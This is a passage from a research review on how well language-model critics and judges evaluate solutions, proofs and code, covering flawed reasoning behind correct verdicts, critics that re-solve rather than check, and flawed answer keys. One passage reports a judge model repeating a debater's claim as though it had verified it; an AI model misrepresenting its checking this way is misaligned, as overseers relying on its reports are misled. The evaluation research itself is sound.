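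The model's treatment of valid proofs gives some support to the first explanation. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had rejected. In 94 of them, the model had been too strict, treating conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation as real errors. When the model raises the same kind of quibble about an invalid proof, it reaches the correct verdict for a poor reason.

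Verdicts do not always distinguish models as well as they did here. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) scores judges of paired answers on how closely their reasons match human reasons, which it calls rationale consistency. Verdict accuracy was approaching its ceiling and could not cleanly separate GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the other models, while rationale consistency still showed clear differences.

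### Explanations of software bugs

A bug report with a wrong explanation can mislead the programmer who has to fix the bug, even if the program really is faulty. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C. A function removes an item from a cache's index, frees the memory that holds the item, and then writes the item's name to a log. The last step is a use-after-free, meaning that the program reads memory it has already freed. An outdated comment wrongly suggests that the removal already frees the memory. A model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free on the line just after the removal. It correctly judged the function vulnerable and identified the type of bug, but a programmer who fixed the line it named would leave the real bug in place.

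Hu and colleagues tested how common such explanations are by giving four models 64 pairs of real functions. Each pair consisted of a function with a use-after-free bug and its repaired version. Two security experts read every response. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The paper's summary gives a figure of approximately 60% for correct verdicts that came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed results don't contain that figure, but they do contain a similar one with a much narrower scope. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as previously published security bugs, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited outside knowledge. Unverifiable claims, for example about code the model couldn't see, appeared in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model,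 but this is a share of all responses, not just those with a correct verdict. Even if no response had both faults, these rates could add up to 60% of the correct verdicts only if nearly all the faulty responses had the right verdict. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a correct verdict had bad reasons.

In the same audit, the models named the right type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Their accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that they called 56% to 69% of these functions vulnerable, so each model must have named a different type of bug, or none, in at least three quarters of its correct alarms. Some of those alarms may still have been justified, because a function can contain more than one bug.

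Hu and colleagues then ran a larger test with six models, which had to record their reasoning in a fixed format that software could check against the code. Flaws in the reasoning were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. For example, 39% of the records in each group contained an error about when the code allocated or released memory. The record contradicted itself or the verdict in 64% of cases with a correct verdict and 59% of cases with an incorrect one. The two groups differed by no more than five percentage points on any check in the comparison.

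Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But one would also expect equal rates if the verdicts are mostly guesses, since luck then decides which ones are correct. For one type of bug, where a program fails to release a resource, the models flagged 75% of the faulty functions and 73% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than chance. Some of the checks also catch omissions that may not have affected the verdict, such as leaving a variable off a list, so a record can fail one of these checks and still contain the argument that matters.

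### Easy tasks, hard tasks and shortcuts

If guessing is the main cause, unsupported verdicts should be rarer on easy tasks, where a critic seldom needs to guess. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study created pairs of answers in which one contained a single planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. Seven models chose the better answer and gave a brief reason. Since the planted error was known, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could check whether the reason identified it.

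Most of the seven models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on most parts of this test. Li and colleagues sampled 100 reasons behind correct choices from each model, and 78 of the 700 (11%) did not identify the planted error. A human reviewer read all 78 and thought 10 were adequate, which lowers the figure to about 10%. However, the reviewer could see Claude's labels and may have been inclined to agree with them.

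Li and colleagues also looked at 245 harder pairs, each of which at least one of the seven models had judged wrongly. On these pairs, 83.3% of the checked reasons behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices identified the error, compared with 44.4% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. This difference could easily be luck, because the percentages fit about five out of six reasons for Pro and four out of nine for Flash. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, running from 50 to 100 for Pro and from 11 to 78 for Flash.

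Their way of combining the two measures is more useful than this comparison. Multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its correct choices that had a good reason gives its supported share, the percentage of all items it judged correctly for a good reason. On the harder pairs, GPT-4o-mini had good reasons for 75.0% of its correct choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 85.7%. But GPT-4o-mini chose correctly only about 27% of the time, so its supported share was 20.3%, against 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These estimates also depend on very few reasons, but they don't give a high score to a model that is rarely right.

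How often a given model checks an answer before judging it can depend on what else is in the prompt, as well as on difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines how models judge an answer after reading arguments by a proposer and a critic. When two Qwen3.5 models reached a correct verdict, they had nearly always worked out or evaluated the answer for themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss did so too when it couldn't rely on agreement between the two sides. When it could see both sides' opening statements, it tended to skip the checking, for instance by repeating one side's claim as though it had verified it, but its verdict could still be correct.

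### How far the rates can be compared

The studies' figures range from about a tenth of correct verdicts to more than three quarters:

| Study | Work under review | Who checked the reasons, and against what | Correct verdicts with inadequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pairs of answers, one with a planted error | Claude Sonnet 4.6, against the planted error | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a human critique | 26%, 34% and 44% for three models |
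| Tang and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | Graduate students, against a reference solution | 32% |
| Kong and colleagues | University-level proofs | gpt-oss-120b, against expert annotations | Somewhere from 0% to 50% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections |
| Hu and colleagues | Functions in C | Two security experts, against the known bug | At least 75% of correct alarms did not name the right type of bug |

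These numbers shouldn't be averaged or used to rank the fields, because each study used different models, a different mix of easy and hard items, and a different definition of an inadequate reason. For example, naming the type of a bug is a different requirement from finding the faulty line, and the model in the cache example met only the first. The figures also don't provide a standard way to convert a verdict score into a critique score, since a critic with 80% verdict accuracy might have supported reasons for 70% of the items or for 20%.

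Some of the reasons judged inadequate may have been sound. Li and colleagues told their evaluator to reject any reason that named an error other than the planted one, even if that error was real. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with human critiques, but two careful people can object to different things in the same answer. The problem is worse for work with several faults. In ReaLMistake, about 39% of the word problems written by Llama 2 both broke a stated requirement and contained faulty reasoning, going by the percentages Kamoi and colleagues report. A critic that correctly described only one of these faults could still fail a comparison with a reference that stressed the other. But several faults also make it easier to hit one by luck. If three steps in an eight-step solution are wrong, a random guess at a faulty step is right three times in eight.

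There is much less evidence about approvals than about rejections. The two studies of paired answers include no approvals, since the models only had to choose the better answer. VerifierBench gives full marks for every correct approval. Tang and colleagues examined approvals, but counted one as unsupported only if the critique also claimed an error in the solution. A critic that skimmed a sound solution and wrote that every step looked fine would pass, and so would one that ignored the steps, solved the problem itself and found that the answers matched.

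## Critics that solve the problem instead of checking the reasoning

A critic can reach a verdict on the coin solution by inspection or by re-solving. Inspection means checking whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. The solution correctly lists eight equally likely outcomes but then wrongly claims that "fewer than two heads" includes exactly two, so the critic rejects it and can point to the faulty sentence. Re-solving means putting the solution aside, counting the four outcomes with no heads or one head, getting 1/2, and rejecting the solution because its answer is 7/8.

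A critic that re-solves the problem and reports only its result would produce Critique C ("Incorrect. The answer should be 1/2."). It needs the question and the last line of the solution, but not the reasoning in between.

Real critiques often mix solving the problem with checking the reasoning. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows a critic's check of a solution about cutting a small cube from the corner of a 4 by 2 by 2 block. The critic recalculates the surface area of the block, gets 40, as the solution did, marks step 1 correct and moves on to step 2. The critic redoes the work, but one step at a time, so a different result would have shown which step was wrong.

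Instructions don't always determine whether a critic checks the reasoning or solves the problem itself. *Critique to Verify* (2025) prompts the critic for a numbered, step-by-step analysis of a solution, but defines the verdict by whether the final answer is correct. A critic could work out its own answer, compare it with the solution's to reach a verdict, and then write the analysis to fit.

### The score of a critic that never reads the steps

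Suppose a critic works only by re-solving, on problems that have one right answer each. It solves a share s of the problems. When its answer and the one under review are both wrong, they coincide with probability m. Its acceptance rate on sound work and its rejection rate on flawed work are then

a = s

r = 1 − (1 − s) × m

A critic that solves the problem itself and compares final answers approves a right answer only if its own is right, and a wrong answer only if it reached the same one. If it solves 90% of the problems and its wrong answers match the flawed solution's answer 20% of the time, it approves 90% of the sound solutions and rejects 98% of the flawed ones. Its Balanced F1 is then about 94, even though it hasn't checked any of the reasoning. This calculation assumes that the problems with sound and flawed solutions are equally hard for it.

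On harder problems, the acceptance rate should fall more than the rejection rate. If s falls from 90% to 50%, the acceptance rate drops by 40 points but the rejection rate by only 8. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The acceptance rate on right answers rose steadily as problems got easier, while the rejection rate on wrong answers showed no clear trend.

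A critic that re-solves the problem can even do worse than one that guesses. Some of the reasoning problems have only three possible answers. If the critic always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer. It also approves a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, which happens half the time if both mistakes are random. It therefore judges 0% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers correctly, an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues explain critics' below-chance results on hard problems of this kind in this way.

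Other results don't fit a critic that only re-solves the problem. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Under the formula, an r of 17% requires m to be at least 83%, even if the critic solves none of the problems. Independent mistakes are unlikely to match that often when the answer could be almost any number. A faulty answer key could explain part of the result, but it seems more likely that the critic read the solutions and accepted them because they were better written. Zhou and colleagues also think that strong models' errors are hard to catch because their wrong solutions are internally consistent, while weak models' solutions often contradict themselves.

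### How often critics re-solve

Zhou and colleagues also looked in the critiques for signs that the critic had worked out its own solution. They sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's critiques of them for these signs and for mistakes in any such solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a correct answer contained such a mistake.

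In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and either of those two will do, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o agreed in its critique that there were six possible outcomes and two favourable ones. It then insisted that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had moved, gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution. (One ball out of six would be 1/6.)

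The 39.1% covers only one model's wrongful rejections and is not a rate of re-solving, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. There is no matching figure for critiques that approved a correct answer, so some of the mistakes may not have caused the rejection. The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini also counted any statement of what is actually true about the problem as a solution, even an implicit or partial one. Critique A of the coin solution is a good example of inspection, but it would count because it states that fewer than two means zero or one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has a similar limitation. It found that two models nearly always worked out or evaluated the answer for themselves, which covers both routes.

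Khalifa and colleagues found that re-solving the problem lowered critics' scores. They asked off-the-shelf reasoning models to judge the steps of solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Many replies had no usable verdict, sometimes because the model tried to solve the problem from scratch. Others ran out of space or repeated themselves, and the researchers don't report how common each cause was. They then trained the models on 1,000 checks that had the right format and agreed with human labels for every step. This made unusable replies rarer for every model except one. The original scores were therefore low partly because of a habit, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to the models' training, rather than an inability to check steps.

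### Work on which re-solving fails

If a critic can solve a problem and the solution under review has the wrong answer, both routes lead to rejection. On other kinds of work, they can lead to different verdicts:

| Work under review | Verdict by inspection | Verdict by re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, but a flawed step | Incorrect | Correct |
| Valid answer that differs from the critic's own valid answer | Correct | Incorrect |
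| Flawed proof of a true statement | Incorrect | Correct |
| Sound solution to a problem the critic can't solve | Correct, if the critic can follow the steps | Incorrect |

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) discusses a ProcessBench item in which faulty reasoning leads to the right answer. The problem is to find tan 315°. The solution has sine positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. These signs are reversed, but the tangent is −1 either way. A critic that checks the solution by working out −1 for itself would approve it, whereas the human annotators marked the statement about the signs as an error.

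A 3SAT problem, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, can have several valid answers. If the only condition is "x or y", making only x true is valid, and so is making only y true. A critic that found one of these answers itself and compared it with the other would reject a valid solution, even though that solution is easy to check. The same problem arises with computer programs, since many different programs can do the same job.

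A proof question already states the conclusion, so a critic that proves the theorem again still doesn't know whether the proof it was given is valid. VerifierBench, for example, includes a flawed proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. The conclusion is true, and any other attempt at the proof would reach it too. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) consists of solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems, in which human experts graded every step. Open-ended problems make up 78.5% of the benchmark so that critics can't rely on a remembered answer.

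A critic may still be able to check a solution to a problem it cannot solve. GPT-4 failed to find 1/a + 1/b from a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, but it correctly approved a solution that derived ab = 43/3 and then 7 ÷ (43/3) = 21/43. This is only weak evidence that it could follow the algebra, because GPT-4 approved most sound solutions in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Inspection can also require knowledge that the critic lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's performance depends heavily on whether it can answer the question itself. One task in their data is to compare the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership interests between companies. The answer is an essay, so a judge has no short result to compare, and it can't tell which statements are false if it doesn't know the accounting rules.

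### Do critique scores measure anything besides solving?

If critics did nothing but re-solve, a critique benchmark would be a roundabout exam in the same subject, with no discriminant validity.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and critics on nine datasets. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate critics, and how easy a dataset was to solve correlated strongly with how easy it was to judge. Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems were easier to judge than their solving difficulty would suggest, but matrix multiplication and questions about factual knowledge were not. A completed Sudoku is quick to check, however long it took to fill in. Checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, so on such items a verdict score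 can hardly differ from an exam score.

Critics in the same study were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Re-solving the problem would have this effect, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which raises m. But a critic that read the steps might also accept a wrong answer because the steps resembled those it would write.

Two studies compared judging and solving on the same problems. In *JudgeBench* (2024), models had to pick the better of two answers. A model's accuracy as a judge closely tracked its accuracy as a solver, except in coding, where every model did better as a solver. *S2J* (2025) found that models misjudged answers to between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. A critic that reliably solved those problems and compared its own answers with the ones it was judging would make none of these errors,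 so the models either didn't use this method or used it badly.

How closely judging ability tracks solving ability also depends on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a model's solving ability and the average of its acceptance and rejection rates. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their averages as judges differed by about 10 points. On a harder set, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both averaged about 70% as judges.

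Kong and colleagues made a similar comparison with proofs. Eleven models tried to prove 31 doctoral-level statements and also judged 91 existing proofs of the same statements. Their scores as critics depend partly on the reasons they gave for their judgments.

| Score as a critic | Rank correlation with proving ability |
|---|---|
| Rejection rate on flawed proofs | 0.784 |
| Acceptance rate on sound proofs | −0.492 |
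| Balanced F1 | 0.214 |

Better provers tended to reject more flawed proofs but also more sound ones, and these two effects largely cancelled out in Balanced F1. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, approved 53% of the sound proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8, the third best, approved 96%. GLM-5.2, the seventh-best prover, had the highest Balanced F1.

The low correlation for Balanced F1 does not clearly demonstrate discriminant validity. With only 11 models, the true correlation could be between about −0.45 and 0.7. Some of the separation also comes from differences in strictness, which is not a skill at either critique or proving.

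The kinds of error that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed are better evidence of a real difference. Of the 94 proofs it got wrong, only 28 failed because of faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure. As a critic, it approved 112 flawed proofs by various models, and 99 of them had these faults. It seems to avoid such faults in its own proofs more easily than it spots them when checking proofs, although the comparison also depends on which faults the benchmark's 888 proofs contained.

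Judging looks easier than solving in Hard2Verify. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps of their own solutions, and on most problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. If a model approved all its own steps, the two shares would be equal, so on those problems the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

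*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a much larger gap between answering questions and judging answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4, whose judgments were treated as correct, agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on other answers. The 95.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those answers were wrong. If 95% were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would score about as well.

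These findings are compatible because Hard2Verify compares the difficulty of two tasks for the same model, while a correlation measures how closely the models' rankings on the two tasks agree. Every student in a class might find marking an exam easier than sitting it, and the best student could still be the best marker.

The correlations come from different samples and scores. Lu and colleagues included very small models, and a wide range of general ability raises the correlation between almost any two tests. Their critics judged puzzles and questions with short final answers, which can often be checked by solving the problem again. That doesn't work for the proofs that Kong and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues also report accuracy rather than Balanced F1, which heavily penalises a strong prover that rejects too much.

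### Comparing critics that solve equally well

A stricter test would ask whether a critique score forecasts usefulness to an overseer among models that are equally good at solving. Partial correlation estimates this from three ordinary correlations. If c is the critique score, u is usefulness and e is the score on a plain exam in the subject, then

ρ(c,u given e) = [ρ(c,u) − ρ(c,e) × ρ(e,u)] / √[(1 − ρ(c,e)²) × (1 − ρ(e,u)²)]

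The product in the numerator is the correlation expected between critique score and usefulness if solving ability were their only link. The denominator rescales the remainder to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that critique score correlates 0.60 with usefulness and 0.85 with solving score, and that solving score correlates 0.65 with usefulness. The partial correlation between critique score and usefulness, controlling for solving score, is then 0.60 − 0.5525 = 0.0475 divided by about 0.40, which is about 0.12. Nearly all of the critique benchmark's apparent ability to predict usefulness comes from its overlap with the exam, which predicts usefulness slightly better on its own.

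The partial correlation is sensitive to its inputs, and would be about 0.37 if critique score and usefulness correlated 0.70 instead of 0.60. With only 11 models, as in Kong and colleagues' comparison, an estimate of 0.12 would be compatible with true values from about −0.55 to 0.7, so a useful study would need many more critics. Critiques could still be useful even if the partial correlation were low, because solving ability may be the reason they help. In that case, an overseer could choose a critic by its exam results and skip the critique benchmark.

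### What an independent answer is worth

Deriving an answer independently is a legitimate way to check work. If two people count the same ballots separately and get the same total, both counts become more credible. The re-solving critic with s = 90% and m = 20% would be a very good filter. If half of the solutions it judged were sound, about 98% of those it approved would be right.

Knowing how to solve a problem can also help a critic check the reasoning. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for working on open mathematical problems. One of its critics accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on an unsupported technical claim. When GPT-5.5-Pro was given only this proof, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After it was given a human solution, it identified the missing part as substantial and recommended major revisions.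 This is only one case, but it suggests that a critic may need some idea of what a solution requires before it can judge how much a gap matters. A benchmark that removed all solving ability from its scores would also fail to measure some of this judgement.

But an independent answer on its own, like critique C, gives an overseer little to inspect. In the bags example, an overseer who trusted GPT-4o would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

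A critic could show its full derivation, but then someone has to check that too, and it may be as long and difficult as the original solution. The derivation is much more useful if the critic also finds the first point where the solution departs from it and explains which of the two is wrong there. A different step isn't necessarily wrong, since the solution may use another valid method.

### Tests that separate the two routes

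A benchmark can include more solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, like the one for tan 315°, and report scores on them separately. A critic that rejects most flawed solutions with wrong answers but few flawed solutions with right answers is probably relying on the answer. The two groups need errors of similar difficulty, however, because a mistake that doesn't change the answer may be harder to notice. A benchmark can also use solutions that stop before the final answer, so that the critic has nothing to compare with its own answer. Khalifa and colleagues took their training examples from opening portions of solutions.

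Changing the instructions is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues tried one prompt that told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first and use its own solution as the reference, and another that told it to check correctness step by step. Both produced the same broad trends as the original prompt. The model may take much the same approach whatever the prompt, or the two approaches may lead to the same trends.

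Another approach is to compare a critic's results on problems it can and can't solve. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 ProcessBench problems and, separately, find the first error in a given solution to each one. The models judged solutions correctly 34 to 46 percentage points more often when they had solved the problem. This gap could arise even if critique doesn't depend on solving. The models found the right step in at most 10% of the flawed solutions, so nearly all their correct judgements were approvals of sound ones. If easier problems have more sound solutions, a critic that approves almost everything will be right more often on the problems it can solve. Making this comparison separately for sound and flawed solutions would avoid the problem.

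Numbering the steps from 0 may also have lowered the scores. On the tan 315° problem, GPT-4 described the error exactly but placed it in step 3, while the annotators placed it in step 2.

Giving every critic the right answer removes much of the advantage of a strong solver. Two recent systems do this for practical reasons. *ExComm* (2026) adapts the ProcessBench prompt by adding a reference solution, because it aims to produce accurate critiques, not to test the critic. Its critic uses the intermediate results in the reference to see where an attempt goes wrong and whether it later recovers. The prompt in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) provides a reference solution and also states that the student's answer is wrong, so the critic only has to find the faulty sentence.

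A benchmark that borrowed this design would have to score the location and explanation of the error, since the verdict would be obvious on any problem with a single answer. It would also need stricter rules than the second prompt, which lets an unsure critic list up to five possible locations. It would be better to give the critic only the final answer, because a critic with a full solution might mark the first difference between the two solutions as an error without understanding either. Even then, the score would measure how well a critic explains an error when it already knows the answer, while overseers often need critics most on problems whose answer nobody knows.

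## What depends on the answer key

To score a critic's verdict on a solution, someone must first establish whether the solution is sound. The method that takes the least work is to compare the solution's last line with an answer key, a stored list of correct answers. A program labels the whole solution sound if the two match and flawed if they differ. Luo and colleagues labelled hundreds of thousands of answers this way, using test cases as the key for code.

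If the answer key is right, a wrong final answer proves that the solution contains an error, but a right final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a solution that uses the circumference formula, 2πr, to find the area of a circle with radius 2. The result, 4π, is correct because 2πr and πr² are equal when r = 2, and only then. A critic that objects to the formula has found a real error, but a label based on the key marks the solution as correct, so the objection counts as a false alarm.

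### Right answers with flawed steps

ProcessBench shows how common errors are in solutions with right final answers. Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers before experts checked the steps. The second column below gives the share of right-answer solutions in which the experts found an error. The other two columns are calculations for hypothetical critics, scored on verdicts alone. The first critic judges every step perfectly, while the second always knows the right answer and checks only whether the solution's final answer matches it.

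| Source of problems | Right answers with a flawed step | Balanced F1 of the perfect step-checker, using labels from the key | Balanced F1 of the answer-only critic, using the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 98 | 98 |
| MATH (competition) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 90 | 91 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 81 | 86 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 65 | 79 |

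If the labels came from the answer key, the answer-only critic would score 100 in every row. The choice of label makes little difference on school problems. But on Omni-MATH, with labels from the key, the answer-only critic would score 35 points higher than a critic that judges every step correctly, even though it never reads the steps.

The percentages come from twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models, and newer models may reach correct answers through flawed steps more or less often. The percentages also depend on how strict the experts were. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error, so some of the 259 flawed solutions may lack a justification but contain no false statement.

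For PRIME, Wang and colleagues had 18 experts give each solution to a university-level science or mathematics problem two labels. The outcome label records whether the final answer matches the key. The overall label is positive only if the reasoning is also sound and leads to that answer. The main score uses the overall label, which is negative for the circle solution even though its final answer matches the key.

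The paper reports that 16.98% of responses were "lucky guesses", with a right answer but a flawed derivation. This figure seems to describe the finished benchmark, since the published scores are consistent with 2,527 items, 429 of them lucky guesses, and 429 ÷ 2,527 is 16.98%. It is probably not the rate in ordinary model output, because the benchmark's makers had already removed every solution on which the model gpt-oss-120b gave the same verdict all eight times.

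Even when critics are scored against the overall label, they can do well by checking only the final answer. PRIME gives each critic the reference answer, and a critic that compared final answers perfectly but ignored the derivations would agree with 83.0% of the overall labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison, scored 88.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking scored 78.9%. Scoring the lucky guesses separately is much more informative. CompassVerifier, a model built to compare answers, judged only 4.66% of them correctly. Of the eight models with published scores on this subset, gpt-oss-120b did best, at 45.92%. Its score is probably too low, because the selection kept only items on which it had been inconsistent.

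The choice of label also matters when a verdict serves as a reward. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base once rewarding every correct final answer and once rewarding a correct answer only if gpt-oss-120b also approved the derivation. The stricter reward raised the average score over seven tests from 43.2% to 47.1% but lowered the score on one of them, SuperGPQA, from 41.3% to 31.6%.

### Which error counts

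When experts mark the steps of a solution, the key lists errors instead of answers, and the experts need a rule for solutions with more than one error. ProcessBench requires only the first error to be identified, so the experts don't have to judge the steps that build on it.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, labels every step, including the steps after an error. A later step counts as wrong if it relies on the earlier error, and as correct if it corrects the error, abandons it, or doesn't depend on it. Labels of this kind could test whether a critic can identify which later results an error invalidates, but they take more work to produce.

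A first-error label causes a different problem when the first error is trivial. Here is a short proof, invented for illustration, of the claim that n² is even if and only if n is even:

1. Suppose that n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Then n² = 4k, which is even.
3. Therefore n² is even if and only if n is even.

Step 2 should say 4k². The slip is harmless, since 4k² is also even. The proof fails at step 3, because nothing shows that n must be even whenever n² is. Under a first-error rule, the correct output is 2, so a critic that names step 3 and explains the missing half of the proof gets no credit, while one that corrects the exponent gets the point.

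VerifierBench avoids this by separating fatal errors from recoverable ones. Kong and colleagues' examples of fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence, as in step 3, and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. The missing exponent would be recoverable. Under VerifierBench's scoring, a critic would get 0.5 for finding only the missing exponent, 0.75 for finding only the missing direction, and 1 for finding both.

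The distinction is less helpful for proofs whose only errors are recoverable. The annotation guidelines say that such errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof, but the scoring instructions treat any proof that contains one as incorrect. If the proof above had covered both directions and kept its slip in step 2, a critic that called it valid would get zero, even though many mathematicians would also call it valid.

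Experts also find it harder to locate an error than to confirm that a solution is sound. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators all agreed on 80% of the sound solutions that ProcessBench kept, but on only 48% of the flawed ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 96% and 67%. The annotators had reference solutions to help them, and these figures exclude solutions on which they never agreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error locations in the harder parts of the benchmark may be wrong.

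### Real faults that the reference leaves out

A reference critique lists the faults that experts found in a piece of work. Benchmarks use these lists to calculate a critic's precision, the share of its objections that are right. If the list is incomplete, the benchmark counts an objection to a real but unlisted fault as a false alarm.

Suppose a critic reports ten faults. Six are in the answer key, two are real but the annotators missed them, and two are invented. Its measured precision is 6/10, or 60%, but its true precision is 8/10, or 80%. A second critic reports the same six listed faults and two invented ones, so its measured and true precision are both 6/8, or 75%. Both critics have the same recall, which is the share of listed faults that a critic finds. The benchmark would therefore rank the second critic higher, although the first found two more real faults and reported the same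 number of invented ones.

In VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues tell the grading model not to re-examine the proof, and to count an objection as a false alarm if it concerns a step that the experts didn't mark. (Objections to steps after the first fatal error are exempt if the text of the proof supports them.) This keeps the grading model from adding its own mistakes, but it also means that critics get no credit for being more thorough than the experts.

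Planted errors don't solve the problem, because the rest of the work may also have faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. A reviewer's finding counted only if it matched a planted error, so a correct objection to one of Claude's own mistakes lowered the score. Reviews by the same model in a fresh session had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 28.6%, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the shortfall came from correct objections that were marked wrong.

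*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests reviewers on altered research papers and reports only recall, which avoids having to judge objections to unaltered passages. Such an objection might identify a real flaw or invent one, and only an expert could tell which. But recall alone can't penalise a critic that objects to everything. It also depends on the quality of the planted errors, and a manual check of a sample found that only 82.5% were valid. A critic that reported only genuine errors would therefore miss about one in six of the items it was supposed to find.

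There is little direct evidence on how much reference critiques omit. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gives an indirect measure from the human reviews of 3,900 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. It sorts the possible subjects of a review into 23 subcategories, and the average reviewer commented on 5.10 of them. A paper may have no faults in the other subcategories, but a single review that covers so few is a poor standard for deciding that an objection is false.

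Even when researchers admit an error in their paper, the admission may be incomplete. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) took its errors from such admissions and from retraction notices. Some notices didn't name all the results that an error affected, and some papers had smaller errors unrelated to the main one. The paper recommends a second expert review of whatever the models flag.

*AACR-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea before the test. It contains 1,505 review comments on 200 proposed code changes. Some come from human reviews extended with the help of models and others from models alone, and human experts checked them all. A longer list makes it less likely that a true objection goes unrecognised, but it can still omit faults that neither the people nor the models found. It may also favour critics similar to the models that helped write it, because they are likely to find the same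 faults.

### When the key is wrong

A program that fails its tests usually has a bug, but sometimes the tests are at fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected 120 pairs of hardware designs (code that describes the circuits of a chip), with one version in each pair that passed a simulated test and one that failed it. Six of the failing versions worked the same as their correct counterparts and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation, such as an artificial delay in the code.

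These six designs made up 5% of the supposedly buggy designs but accounted for half of all the missed bugs recorded for the 12 models that reviewed the code. Without them, 59 misses remained out of 1,368 chances, which implies that the average miss rate fell from about 8% to 4%. The faulty labels had also made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs by one code generator. All of these misses came from three of the labels, and nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's other bugs. Good critics' errors concentrate on bad labels in this way because the critics tend to give the same correct answer, which is then scored as a miss.

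The usual weakness of an answer key for factual questions is that it can't list every acceptable answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact matching with human judgements of 141 answers. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). The causes included paraphrases, incomplete lists and partly wrong references.

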